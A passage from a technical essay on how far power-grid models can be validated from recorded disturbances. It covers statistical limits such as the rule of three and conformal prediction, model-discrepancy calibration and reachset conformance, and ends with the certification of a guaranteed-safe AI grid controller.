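Proof is possible in mathematics, where the premises are fixed and complete, which Oreskes and colleagues call a closed system. Models of nature are open because their inputs are incomplete, they average over fine detail, and the measurements rest on assumptions. Grid models are open for the same reasons. Nobody knows which appliances each consumer has switched on, and a composite load model replaces thousands of different motors with a few average ones.

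Errors in an open model can also cancel each other out, as they did in AEMO's older load model at Ringwood, and a modeller who checks only the final match may see no sign of them.

Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer the word "confirmation". A match makes a model more probable, and many varied matches make it more probable still, but they never make it certain. They also criticise a common practice in hydrology, in which modellers calibrate with half of the data and "verify" with the other half. The second comparison usually fails and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second half becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy".

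In a review of five studies that returned to groundwater models years later, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in a way they didn't expect. Some modellers had calibrated their models to short records that covered too few of the possible conditions.

Five groundwater models are a small sample from another field. Grids are also easier to model than groundwater in one respect, because people built the generators and lines, so engineers can look up many designs and test many parts separately. The logical argument applies to every claim about the physical world, including the claim that a bridge will hold, so it cannot help an engineer decide which models to distrust.

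The dispute is partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) noted that some ecologists considered it essential while others considered it impossible. If it means judging that a model is good enough for a stated use, the argument that models can't be proved true doesn't rule it out. Oreskes and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what is good enough. For a grid model, the claim could be that it predicts the lowest frequency to within 0.05 hertz after any single loss of up to 2 gigawatts. Engineers can test this claim, and each test makes it more or less credible.

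### Fitting a recording and predicting one

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a correct prediction is better evidence than an equally good fit to known data. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the answer depends on the risk of overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce those errors along with the real pattern. Such a model fits the known data very well but may predict new measurements poorly, because their errors will be different.

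The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an example of two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest. Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe it, because the theory and the data are the same in both cases.

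The theories may also differ. If an outsider can examine both, the outsider can check directly for overfitting with the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by

$$\ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best fit}) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose one load model has 3 adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of −52 at its best fit, and another has 12 parameters and a log-likelihood of −47. Their scores are −55 and −59. The second model fits the recordings better but will probably predict worse, because its nine extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by only five.

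Penny's prediction matters when the outsider doesn't know the theories or how the scientists built them. A regulator who receives a plant model from a manufacturer is often in this position. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit her data, as Annie may have done.

The Akaike score estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source, so a good score doesn't show that the model will predict a new kind of event. A good fit can also mislead without overfitting. Zhu and colleagues estimated load models from one mild fault, and the models failed on severe faults even though the data contained no noise to overfit.

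Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, assesses a match more directly. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the earlier governor example, the loss of 1 gigawatt is a fairly severe test of the combined response of governors and load, but it doesn't test whether the governors have a limit at 1.2 gigawatts, even if the engineers predicted the event in advance.

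### When an adjustment has independent support

Engineers can reasonably reject the charge that they force their models to fit when other evidence supports their adjustments. If a site visit shows that a stabiliser is out of service, the engineer has to switch it off in the model, whether or not that improves the fit. Of the changes to the 1996 western model, the detailed converter controls had this kind of support, but the share of motors in the load largely did not.

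Philosophers have made similar arguments. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special value of prediction was imaginary. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and those reasons make it stronger. More recently, the philosopher of science John Worrall used the wave theory of light as an example. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from an experiment, but the calculation assumes that light is a wave. The result supports that wavelength only if there is separate evidence for the wave theory.

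The same reasoning applies when engineers use a grid recording to set a parameter. A recording can give good evidence of how many motors of a certain type are connected if laboratory tests have already established how that type behaves. If the motor model is doubtful, the fitted number may be precise but meaningless.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, defend using the same data for calibration and confirmation. They consider sixteen straight lines, formed from four possible slopes and four possible intercepts. The data are more probable under some lines than under others. Comparing these probabilities both identifies the best line and measures how strongly the data favour it over the others. Steele and Werndl argue that the data can also favour one general type of model over another in this way.

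However, such a comparison only ranks the models it includes, so if every candidate omits the dip counter in a data centre's backup supply, the top-ranked model will too. In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) acknowledge that some statistical methods do support using separate test data. In one of these, cross-validation, researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest.

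The engineers are right that a well-supported correction made after an event can be good evidence, and that it would be wasteful to ignore a rare recording during calibration. But the independent support for a correction is often only partial. For example, documents may show that a limiter exists without giving its setting. Engineers also tend to look for errors only until the curves match, so each correction may be well supported while other errors that would spoil the match remain undiscovered. Testing the model on a held-out event is a good check on this habit.

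Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that known data also have an advantage, because people are less likely to have manipulated data to fit a hypothesis if the hypothesis was designed to fit the data. Fabrication is less of a concern for grid data because instruments record them automatically. But engineers who test a prediction still have to reconstruct the state of the grid before the event, and where values are uncertain, they can choose ones that favour their model. They can guard against this by fixing the reconstruction before they compare the predicted and measured curves.

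### The rule of three

Suppose a model has correctly predicted $n$ held-out events in a row. If it has a probability $p$ of failing on each event, and the events are independent, the probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes such a perfect record unlikely. To find the value of $p$ at which the record would have only a 5 percent chance, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

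For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above the limit, a perfect record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the limit.

The rule also works for time. If failures occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the probability of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which reaches 5 percent when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. The table gives the exact limits for events and the approximate ones for years:

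| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 events | 26% of events |
| 30 events | 9.5% of events |
| 300 events | 1.0% of events |
| 20 years | 0.15 a year |
| 30,000 years | 0.0001 a year |

A model that fails about one time in ten could still make thirty correct predictions in a row, and a grid that averages one blackout every six or seven years could go twenty years without one. To show from experience alone that blackouts happen no more than once in 10,000 years, operators would need 30,000 years without one.

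These figures are upper limits on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the record cannot show that it is. One failure in thirty events would raise the limit from 9.5 to about 15 percent.

Engineers also have to define a failure before they see the results. If they follow NERC's advice and judge the curves without a numerical pass mark, they have no failure count to put into the formula. A rule such as "the simulated lowest frequency is within 0.05 hertz of the measured one" would let them count failures, although a model could pass it and still get the voltages wrong.

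There may be fewer independent events than there seem to be. Predicting all fifteen faults of the Blue Cut fire would justify less confidence in a model than predicting fifteen faults in different places and seasons.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the same limit in software reliability. Its example is a system, such as an aircraft's flight control, that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

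Programmers normally repair each bug they find, so Butler and Finelli asked whether they could measure how quickly a program improves and extrapolate from that rate. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs. But failures would be so rare by then that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

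Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then be expected to run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. Programmers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and each repair brings less improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

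Calibration probably has a similar effect on grid models. Engineers first correct the errors that matter in common disturbances, because those disturbances reveal them. Errors that matter only in a rare cascade can survive for decades.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount, so engineers need a long period without failures before they can trust the repair. Recalibrating a grid model creates the same problem. If the old version made ten correct predictions, engineers can't count them as evidence for the new version unless they show that it still makes them.

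Faster testing can help with some software. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing to the one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.32 years if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. Grid engineers can likewise run a controller through years of simulated disturbances overnight. But this tests the controller against the model and provides no new evidence that the model matches the grid. That evidence comes from real equipment, and engineers can't make real disturbances happen more often.

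### How far other evidence relaxes the limit

Engineers rarely rely on a record of successes alone. They also draw on the laws of physics, component tests and experience with similar equipment. Littlewood and Strigini agree that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but they conclude that such a combination isn't enough to demonstrate very high reliability.

A simple Bayesian calculation shows why. Suppose engineers consider their other evidence to be worth $T_0$ years of operation without a failure. After $T$ further years without one, the upper limit on the failure rate is about

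$$\frac{3}{T_0 + T}.$$

For 20 years of operation to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 years, the other evidence must be equivalent to another 29,980 years of operation. Almost all of the confidence then comes from the engineers' initial assessment.

Engineers may have reason to think that a particular failure is impossible, for example because they have inspected a controller and found no function that could cause it. Suppose they start with a 50 percent probability that the failure is impossible, and assume that if it is possible, it happens once every ten years on average. Twenty years without it raise the probability that it is impossible to 88 percent. If it would happen only once in a thousand years, the same record raises that probability to just 50.5 percent. Operating experience is therefore almost useless for ruling out rare failures.

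Researchers have developed careful versions of this approach for software. Assessors can seldom describe their beliefs completely, so *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* presents a method that uses the partial beliefs they can state and guarantees that any error in the result is on the cautious side. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

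The most useful extra evidence about a grid is often specific. For example, reading an inverter's trip settings can rule out a failure that years of uneventful operation could not. Experience with earlier equipment is evidence about new equipment only to the extent that they are similar, and the two Odessa events showed that a plant could trip for a different reason after a repair.

### When future events differ from past ones

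The rule of three uses the same failure probability for past and future events, so its limit may be wrong if that probability changes. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that a software program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose a model always predicts routine disturbances correctly but fails in half of those that involve new inverters. If new inverters were involved in 1 percent of past events, its failure rate was 0.5 percent, and it had an 86 percent chance of predicting thirty events in a row correctly. After thirty correct predictions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 percent for the failure rate. But if new inverters are involved in 40 percent of future events, the failure rate will be 20 percent.

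The same problem affects records measured in years. If a grid has run for 20 years without a blackout but its present control software is only three years old, the first 17 years of the record describe a different system. Counting only the last three years raises the upper limit on the blackout rate from 0.15 a year to one a year.

Statisticians call a series of events exchangeable if every order of the same outcomes is equally probable, as with cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. Grid disturbances are not exchangeable if the equipment is changing, because an event involving new inverters is more likely to come late in the series.

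### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses exchangeability to put an error margin around a model's predictions. It needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and it works with any model, though a worse model gets a wider margin.

Suppose engineers have 19 held-out events and want a 95 percent margin for the lowest frequency. They run the model on each event and record how far its prediction is from the measured value. If the largest of the 19 errors is 0.03 hertz, they use that as the margin. If the model then predicts a low of 59.80 hertz for a new event, the interval runs from 59.77 to 59.83 hertz.

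The guarantee follows from symmetry. If all 20 events are exchangeable, the new event is no more likely than any other to have the largest error. The chance that it does is at most 1 in 20 (ignoring ties), so the interval contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time. In general, for $n$ held-out events and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position

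$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is greater than $n$, there are too few events for a finite margin. Thirty events can support a guarantee of at most 30/31, or about 97 percent. A guarantee of 99.99 percent needs 9,999 events, so conformal prediction doesn't escape the shortage of data behind the rule of three.

The guarantee is also an average over all events. If 96 percent of disturbances are routine and 4 percent are severe, a method could cover every routine one, miss every severe one and still meet its 95 percent target. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for severe events, but only if they have enough recordings of them.

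When exchangeability fails, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the events have changed. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of future events is of a kind that never appears among the held-out ones, and the rest are drawn as before. The method may miss every new event, so the guaranteed coverage falls to

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha).$$

If 40 percent of events are new, a 95 percent guarantee falls to 57 percent overall and to zero for the new events alone. The method may do better in practice, but one cannot tell from the held-out events whether it will, or what $\varepsilon$ is. If engineers use past records to estimate the error bound for each time step of a guaranteed-safe controller's world model, that bound has the same weakness.

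Some versions of conformal prediction let engineers give more weight to past examples of a type of event when they know it has become more common. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the model's errors on each type of event haven't changed, but it can't help with a type that has never occurred, because there are no past examples to weight. Other versions widen the margin after each miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even when conditions change. But the margin widens only after the model has been wrong, and on a power grid the first miss could be a blackout.

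## How can a model be tested beyond the events on record?

Engineers can create some of the disturbances they need, on the live grid or in a laboratory, and they can choose recorded events that each test something different. Where no test is possible, they can add a term for the model's error or widen the model to allow behaviour that nobody has ruled out. These methods go further than replaying old events, but they all require some knowledge from outside the record about what could go wrong.

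### Disturbing the live grid on purpose

In the usual staged test, engineers take a conventional generator out of normal operation and measure its reactances and time constants, the exciter's gains and limiters, and the governor's settings. Wang and colleagues call this the most direct way to obtain the parameters and put the cost in the United States at $15,000 to $35,000 per generator per test. The test can drive an exciter into its limiter, which ordinary disturbances may not do for years. But it cannot recreate a disturbance on the grid, so it gives little information about how the plant and its neighbours affect one another.

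Operators can also disturb a whole grid, as they did in the West in May 2001 when they disconnected generation at two dams. Bonneville can disturb the grid more gently with a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor near the Chief Joseph dam in Washington State. The resistor mainly absorbs surplus energy after a fault, but switching it on for half a second also sets off the slow swings between north and south. The engineers know exactly when the disturbance began and how large it was, and they can record the state of the grid beforehand instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

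The resistor takes its energy from the spinning rotors. If the rotors store an energy $E$ and the resistor removes $\Delta E$, the frequency falls by about

$$\Delta f = f_0\,\frac{\Delta E}{2E}.$$

Half a second at 1,400 megawatts is 0.7 gigajoules. Drawing that energy from the rotors of a 60-hertz grid that store 500 gigajoules lowers the frequency by 0.04 hertz. Generators totaling 125 gigawatts, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, would store roughly that 500 gigajoules. Consumers don't notice the drop in frequency, and no relay acts.

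A test this mild is good for measuring damping but not for finding trip thresholds, because operators keep it small enough that nothing trips. They also tend to choose a day when the grid has plenty of margin, so the recording may be of little help in modeling a day like 28 April 2025 in Spain, when few plants were controlling the voltage.

### Running real controls against a simulated grid

In a laboratory, engineers can cut the voltage to zero without affecting any consumers. They can connect an inverter to a programmable power supply and apply deep dips, sudden phase jumps and overvoltages until the inverter trips. The results still depend on how the voltage changes, since an instant cut can be harsher than a real fault, as the air-conditioner tests showed.

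If the power supply holds its voltage whatever the inverter does, the test also shares the weakness of playback. Hardware-in-the-loop testing avoids this. A real-time simulator calculates the grid's voltages, typically in steps of about 50 microseconds, and sends them to the actual controller. The controller's commands go back into the simulation and affect the next step. Adding a power amplifier lets engineers test the complete inverter. Manufacturers of high-voltage direct-current links routinely connect the finished control cabinets to such a simulator before delivery, and some grid operators keep replicas so they can repeat the tests after a software update.

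Engineers can also compile the manufacturer's control code into an EMT simulation. The model then includes every protective function in that code, even those engineers would not have thought to write as equations. Such a model could have revealed the hard-coded protections at Odessa, if its code and settings matched those at the site.

Laboratory tests are especially useful for finding protective functions that go unnoticed because faster ones act first. On a test bench, the engineers of plant B near Odessa could have disabled the function that tripped the plant in 2021, repeated the fault within minutes, and seen whether another function acted.

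Engineers still have to choose the right inputs. Suppose they try ten values each for the depth of a dip, its duration, the phase jump, the point in the cycle at which it starts and the time since the last dip. That makes 100,000 combinations. Hardware runs in real time, so at one minute per test, the full set would take 69 days. Compiled code avoids this delay because it can run on many computers at once. But tests with only one or two dips in a row will not reveal the counter that disconnected the Virginia data centres after three dips.

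The simulated grid is also a model, and it may be wrong about the voltages the device will face. Few laboratories can connect more than a handful of controllers at once, so most tests cover one device or one plant. Engineers have to simulate the combined behaviour of hundreds of inverters from different manufacturers.

### Choosing events that differ and predicting them in advance

Many recorded disturbances near a plant contain similar information. Wang and colleagues describe software that automatically picks out the useful ones. It summarises each event by features such as its peak, settling time and damping, and compares these with a library of earlier events. It also uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar patterns, which therefore reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. Events that score as both strong and unusual are used in the calibration.

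The researchers compared two ways of fitting the plant's parameters, using twelve simulated events in several random orders. They either fitted the parameters only to the first event, which the researchers say is current industry practice, or updated them with each new event. Updating gave a much lower prediction error in the typical result they show. The comparison somewhat favours updating, because the error is averaged over all the events, including those already used for fitting.

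Attia and colleagues warn that fitting load and inverter models separately at each location may give parameters that suit one event and fail in others, because these models are often rough approximations. Their method fits the loads together across the whole grid model.

Software that compares curves can misclassify events with different causes, such as plant B's two trips, as repeats. Engineers should also sort events by what tripped, which software version was running and which control modes were active.

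Engineers can use the same sorting to choose which events to hold out. If they split a collection of mild faults at random, the held-out faults will be mild too, and a model like the one Zhu and colleagues fitted to a single mild fault will pass. A harder test is to leave out every event of one kind, such as those with stalled motors, fit the model to the rest, and check whether it predicts the ones left out. Afterwards the engineers can refit the model to all the events. They won't have tested this final version on an unseen kind of event, but they will know how badly their fitting procedure did when one kind was missing from its data.

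Predicting in advance guards against adjusting the simulation until it matches the measurements. For a staged test, engineers can publish the expected curves the day before. For natural disturbances, which they cannot foresee, they can lock the model beforehand and publish a digital fingerprint of its files, rules for reconstructing the grid's initial state, and a definition of failure. When a disturbance occurs, they run the locked version before anyone retunes it.

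The most informative test is one for which plausible models predict different results. In the earlier governor example, model A has no limit on governor response and model B has a limit of 1.2 gigawatts. Model B reaches its limit when the frequency has fallen by 1.2/9 = 0.133 hertz, when governors and load together cover a loss of 1.33 gigawatts. For smaller losses, both models make the same predictions, so no number of correct predictions would favor either one. For a loss of 1.5 gigawatts, model A predicts a fall of 0.15 hertz and model B a fall of 0.30 hertz. One test at that size would distinguish them, but choosing a test this way requires someone to have already thought of model B.

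### Adding a term for the model's own error

In ordinary calibration, the only permitted reason for a mismatch is measurement noise. If the model's equations are wrong, the search for the best fit moves the parameters to compensate. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a framework that gives the structural error a term of its own. In its simplest form, a measurement $z_i$ taken under conditions $x_i$ is

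$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulation with parameters $\theta$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error and $\delta$ is the model discrepancy. The discrepancy is an unknown function that engineers estimate together with the parameters.

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) used a very simple example to show why the term matters. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. Without friction it would produce $\beta x$, with a true efficiency $\beta$ of 0.65. Because of friction, the real output is

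$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x},$$

which bends gradually below the straight line. An analyst who doesn't know about the friction fits the line $\beta x$ to noisy measurements. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the resulting estimates of $\beta$, with their standard deviations in brackets:

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
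|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements over the middle range, the estimate is more than six standard deviations from the true value. More data make this worse, because the error bar shrinks around the wrong number. The estimate also depends on which range the analyst measured. So if grid engineers find that the best value of a physical constant changes with the severity of the event, the model's structure is probably wrong.

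O'Hagan's other example is closer to predicting the lowest frequency after a loss of generation. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and an imperfect model is used to predict its peak temperature. The true peak is 12.17. With 91 measurements from the early warming alone, the model predicts 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Adding measurements that include the peak improves the prediction to 11.85, but it also moves the estimated initial heating rate from 10.57 to 12.77, further from the true value of 10.

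For the simple machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added a discrepancy term and described it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. They assumed the curve was as likely to lie above zero as below it. This corrected predictions within the range of the data, and those predictions improved with more measurements. The error bar on $\beta$ became much wider and stopped shrinking around a wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65.

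Any value of $\beta$ can fit perfectly if the discrepancy makes up the difference. At an effort of 4, the machine produces 2.17. An efficiency of 0.65 predicts 2.6 and needs a discrepancy of −0.43, while an efficiency of 0.5 predicts 2.0 and needs +0.17. The data determine only the sum of the prediction and the discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the analyst's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore influence the estimated parameters however much data arrives. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists measuring several outputs or operating conditions among the ways to better separate the parameters from the discrepancy.

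Extrapolation is even harder because this kind of discrepancy term returns to zero far from the data, so the prediction comes from the uncorrected line. At an effort of 20, the two efficiencies above give predictions of 13 and 10, but the real machine produces 6.5. Taking more measurements at efforts between 0 and 4 doesn't help.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they added realistic knowledge about the friction. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be growing more negative at two points of higher effort. Even with the correct efficiency, an analyst can't extrapolate well without knowing how the discrepancy behaves where there are no measurements. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0. A line with the true efficiency predicts 3.9, while a line with the biased value of 0.565 predicts 3.4, which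 is closer.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, propose a method intended to extrapolate better. It splits the discrepancy between model and reality into a part that remains at the true parameter values and parts caused by wrong values. They report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip manufacturing at temperatures far above those in the data. To separate the parts, the analyst must specify the average of the remaining discrepancy over a chosen region (zero by default).

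The default would be false for the simple machine, because friction always lowers the output. With unlimited data, requiring a zero average between 0 and 4 gives an efficiency of 0.575. Requiring it only between 0 and 0.5, where there is little friction, gives 0.639. The method can therefore work well if the analyst knows where the model is nearly right, but the analyst cannot learn this from the data.

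Thresholds are particularly hard to capture with a smooth discrepancy curve. Suppose engineers fit model A to losses of up to 1 gigawatt, while the real grid has model B's limit. The discrepancy is exactly zero in every event, so if they estimate its likely size from these events, they will conclude that it is negligible. But at 2.5 gigawatts, model A underestimates the fall in frequency by more than a hertz. An engineer who knows that turbines have a maximum output can build a possible limit into the discrepancy, but it may be better to put the limit in the model itself.

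### Widening the model until it contains the recordings

Conformance methods add uncertainty to the model so that it predicts a range of possible frequencies or voltages at each moment instead of a single curve. This range is called the reachable set, and a proof of safety has to cover all of it.

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, defined what the model must satisfy for such a proof to apply to the real system. If $S_r$ is the real system and $S_a$ the simplified model, then

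$$\text{Reach}_t(S_r, u) \subseteq \text{Reach}_t(S_a, u)$$

must hold for every input $u$ and every time $t$. In other words, the model must be an over-approximation, allowing at least everything that the real system can do. If no frequency in the model's set is below 48.8 hertz, the real frequency cannot fall below 48.8 hertz either.

This condition does not require the model to reproduce any complete curve, which can be a problem for relays with timers. Suppose a relay trips when the voltage stays below 80 percent for 40 milliseconds. Every possible curve might rise above 80 percent soon enough to avoid a trip, but at different moments, so the reachable sets could still include voltages below 80 percent for the full 40 milliseconds. The sets alone would then not rule out a trip. A stricter condition, trace conformance, requires the model to be able to produce every complete curve the real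 system can. It allows more kinds of proof but is harder to satisfy.

A single measured value outside the model's set, by more than the measurement error, shows that the model is too narrow and so disproves conformance. Tests cannot prove conformance, because any finite number of values inside the set leaves open what happens under other inputs. Roehm and colleagues therefore choose test inputs that cover as much different behaviour as possible. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, describes the aim as transferring a safety result to all *previous* observations.

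Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show how to calculate the widening. They add uncertain terms to an ordinary model's inputs, initial state and equations. An optimisation program then finds the smallest uncertainty for which the model's range of predictions still contains every recorded curve. They tried this on a simulated pendulum and drone and on measurements from an industrial robot. Cars are another common application, and Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017), in *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*, also tested a wind-turbine model. The method is not yet established for whole grids.

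Choosing the smallest uncertainty is risky for a grid. In the governor example, model A reproduces the 1-gigawatt event exactly, so the program would add no uncertainty to it. To be cautious, engineers have to keep every limit that the recordings have not ruled out, including those the data give no reason to suspect. An older approach, set-membership identification, does this by computing all the parameter values consistent with the measurements. It can include a governor limit only if the engineers have put one in the model.

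### What the wider model costs

The 1-gigawatt event shows only that the governors can supply 0.9 gigawatts, and in the worst case they can supply no more. After a loss of 2.5 gigawatts, lower consumption would then have to cover the remaining 1.6 gigawatts. Consumption falls by 1 gigawatt for each hertz the frequency drops, so the frequency would have to drop by 1.6 hertz, to 48.4 hertz. In Great Britain, relays would start disconnecting consumers before the frequency fell that far.

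Suppose operators want a guarantee that the frequency will fall by no more than 0.5 hertz. If $\Delta P$ is the loss, $K_l$ the load response and $G$ the governor response already proven, they need additional response of

$$R = \Delta P - K_l\,\Delta f_{\max} - G = 2.5 - 0.5 - 0.9 = 1.1\ \text{gigawatts}.$$

The 1.1 gigawatts could come from batteries, but only if engineers have tested those batteries at full output. If the operators cannot find that much, they have to run the grid so that no single loss exceeds 1.4 gigawatts. WSCC's operators imposed a similar restriction after the 1996 blackouts, when they cut the limit on the California–Oregon Intertie by a third until they could trust their model again.

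Some of this expense may be unnecessary. If the real limit is 1.2 gigawatts, 0.8 gigawatts of extra response would be enough, and if model A is right, the grid needs none. Operators could reduce the cost by testing the governors in steps. Disconnecting 2.5 gigawatts straight away would risk the fall of 1.6 hertz, but smaller losses first would make the last test safer:

| Deliberate loss | Worst-case fall before the test | Fall if the governors reach no limit | Governor response then proven |
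|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 0.60 Hz | 0.15 Hz | 1.35 GW |
| 2.0 GW | 0.65 Hz | 0.20 Hz | 1.80 GW |
| 2.5 GW | 0.70 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 2.25 GW |

After the first step, the extra response needed would be down from 1.1 to 0.65 gigawatts. If the frequency fell by 0.30 hertz instead of 0.15 in that test, the engineers would have found the limit of 1.2 gigawatts and could stop testing.

This calculation ignores the deeper dip in the first seconds, before the frequency settles, and treats the governor limit as the only unknown. If a larger loss also caused some inverters to trip, the frequency could fall further than the table's "worst case". A model that omits such a mechanism does not over-approximate the real grid, however wide its other margins are.

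### How far containing past curves goes

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that nobody can certify exact conformance from finite data. What they offer is a probability that the model will contain a new curve. If engineers used $n$ recorded cases to set $d$ amounts of uncertainty, and the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the average probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

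With one adjustable amount and 19 cases, this gives 95 percent, as in the earlier conformal prediction example. With 30 disturbances, it gives 84 percent for five amounts and only 23 percent for 24. Describing the uncertainty with more adjustable amounts can therefore weaken the guarantee. In the researchers' pendulum example, which has five amounts, guaranteeing 95 percent coverage with very high confidence takes 500 curves, and guaranteeing 98 percent takes about 1,160. Few power plants have recordings of that many disturbances.

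Laboratory tests of single devices could supply more cases if engineers could combine the results. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can under certain conditions. If each component's model over-approximates that component's behavior, the model that connects them over-approximates the behavior of the whole system, even when the components' outputs feed back into one another. Engineers could then test each plant separately and still draw a conclusion about the grid.

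The statistical guarantee also carries over, but $d$ is now the total number of uncertain amounts across all plants. For 100 plants with five amounts each, $d$ is 500, and a 95 percent guarantee requires 9,999 tests of every plant. At a minute per test, that takes about a week of hardware-in-the-loop testing per plant, which is demanding but possible.

Two conditions are harder to meet on a grid. First, the proof assumes that feedback arrives at least one time step later, whereas a phasor model solves for all voltages and currents at the same instant, so engineers would have to adapt either the model or the proof. Second, the tests of each plant must be statistically similar to the conditions that a new grid disturbance would create there. To generate such tests, engineers need to know what voltages the next severe disturbance will produce, but they wanted to use the grid model to predict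 those voltages.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried their method on a car's brake system. They fitted a model to six braking tests with different temperatures and surface conditions, and its predictions contained the curves from two further tests. They note that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests and more varied inputs, since it applies only to future cases exchangeable with the recorded ones.

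When a manufacturer changes the system, for example with a software update, engineers can immediately widen the model by a margin based on their own judgement and check whether it is still safe. But the model has no statistical guarantee until they have enough measurements of the changed system. Plant B near Odessa was in this position after its second repair.

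## Can a guaranteed-safe grid controller be certified on historical data alone?

A safety proof needs a model that allows for everything the grid might do. Historical data can't show that a model meets this requirement, although they can reveal its errors. An AI controller also changes how the grid runs, so old recordings become less relevant once it is operating. To certify one, engineers would need evidence that disturbance records don't contain, such as the trip settings of individual plants and the code in their inverters.

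### A correct proof about the wrong grid

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each design has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check its behaviour.

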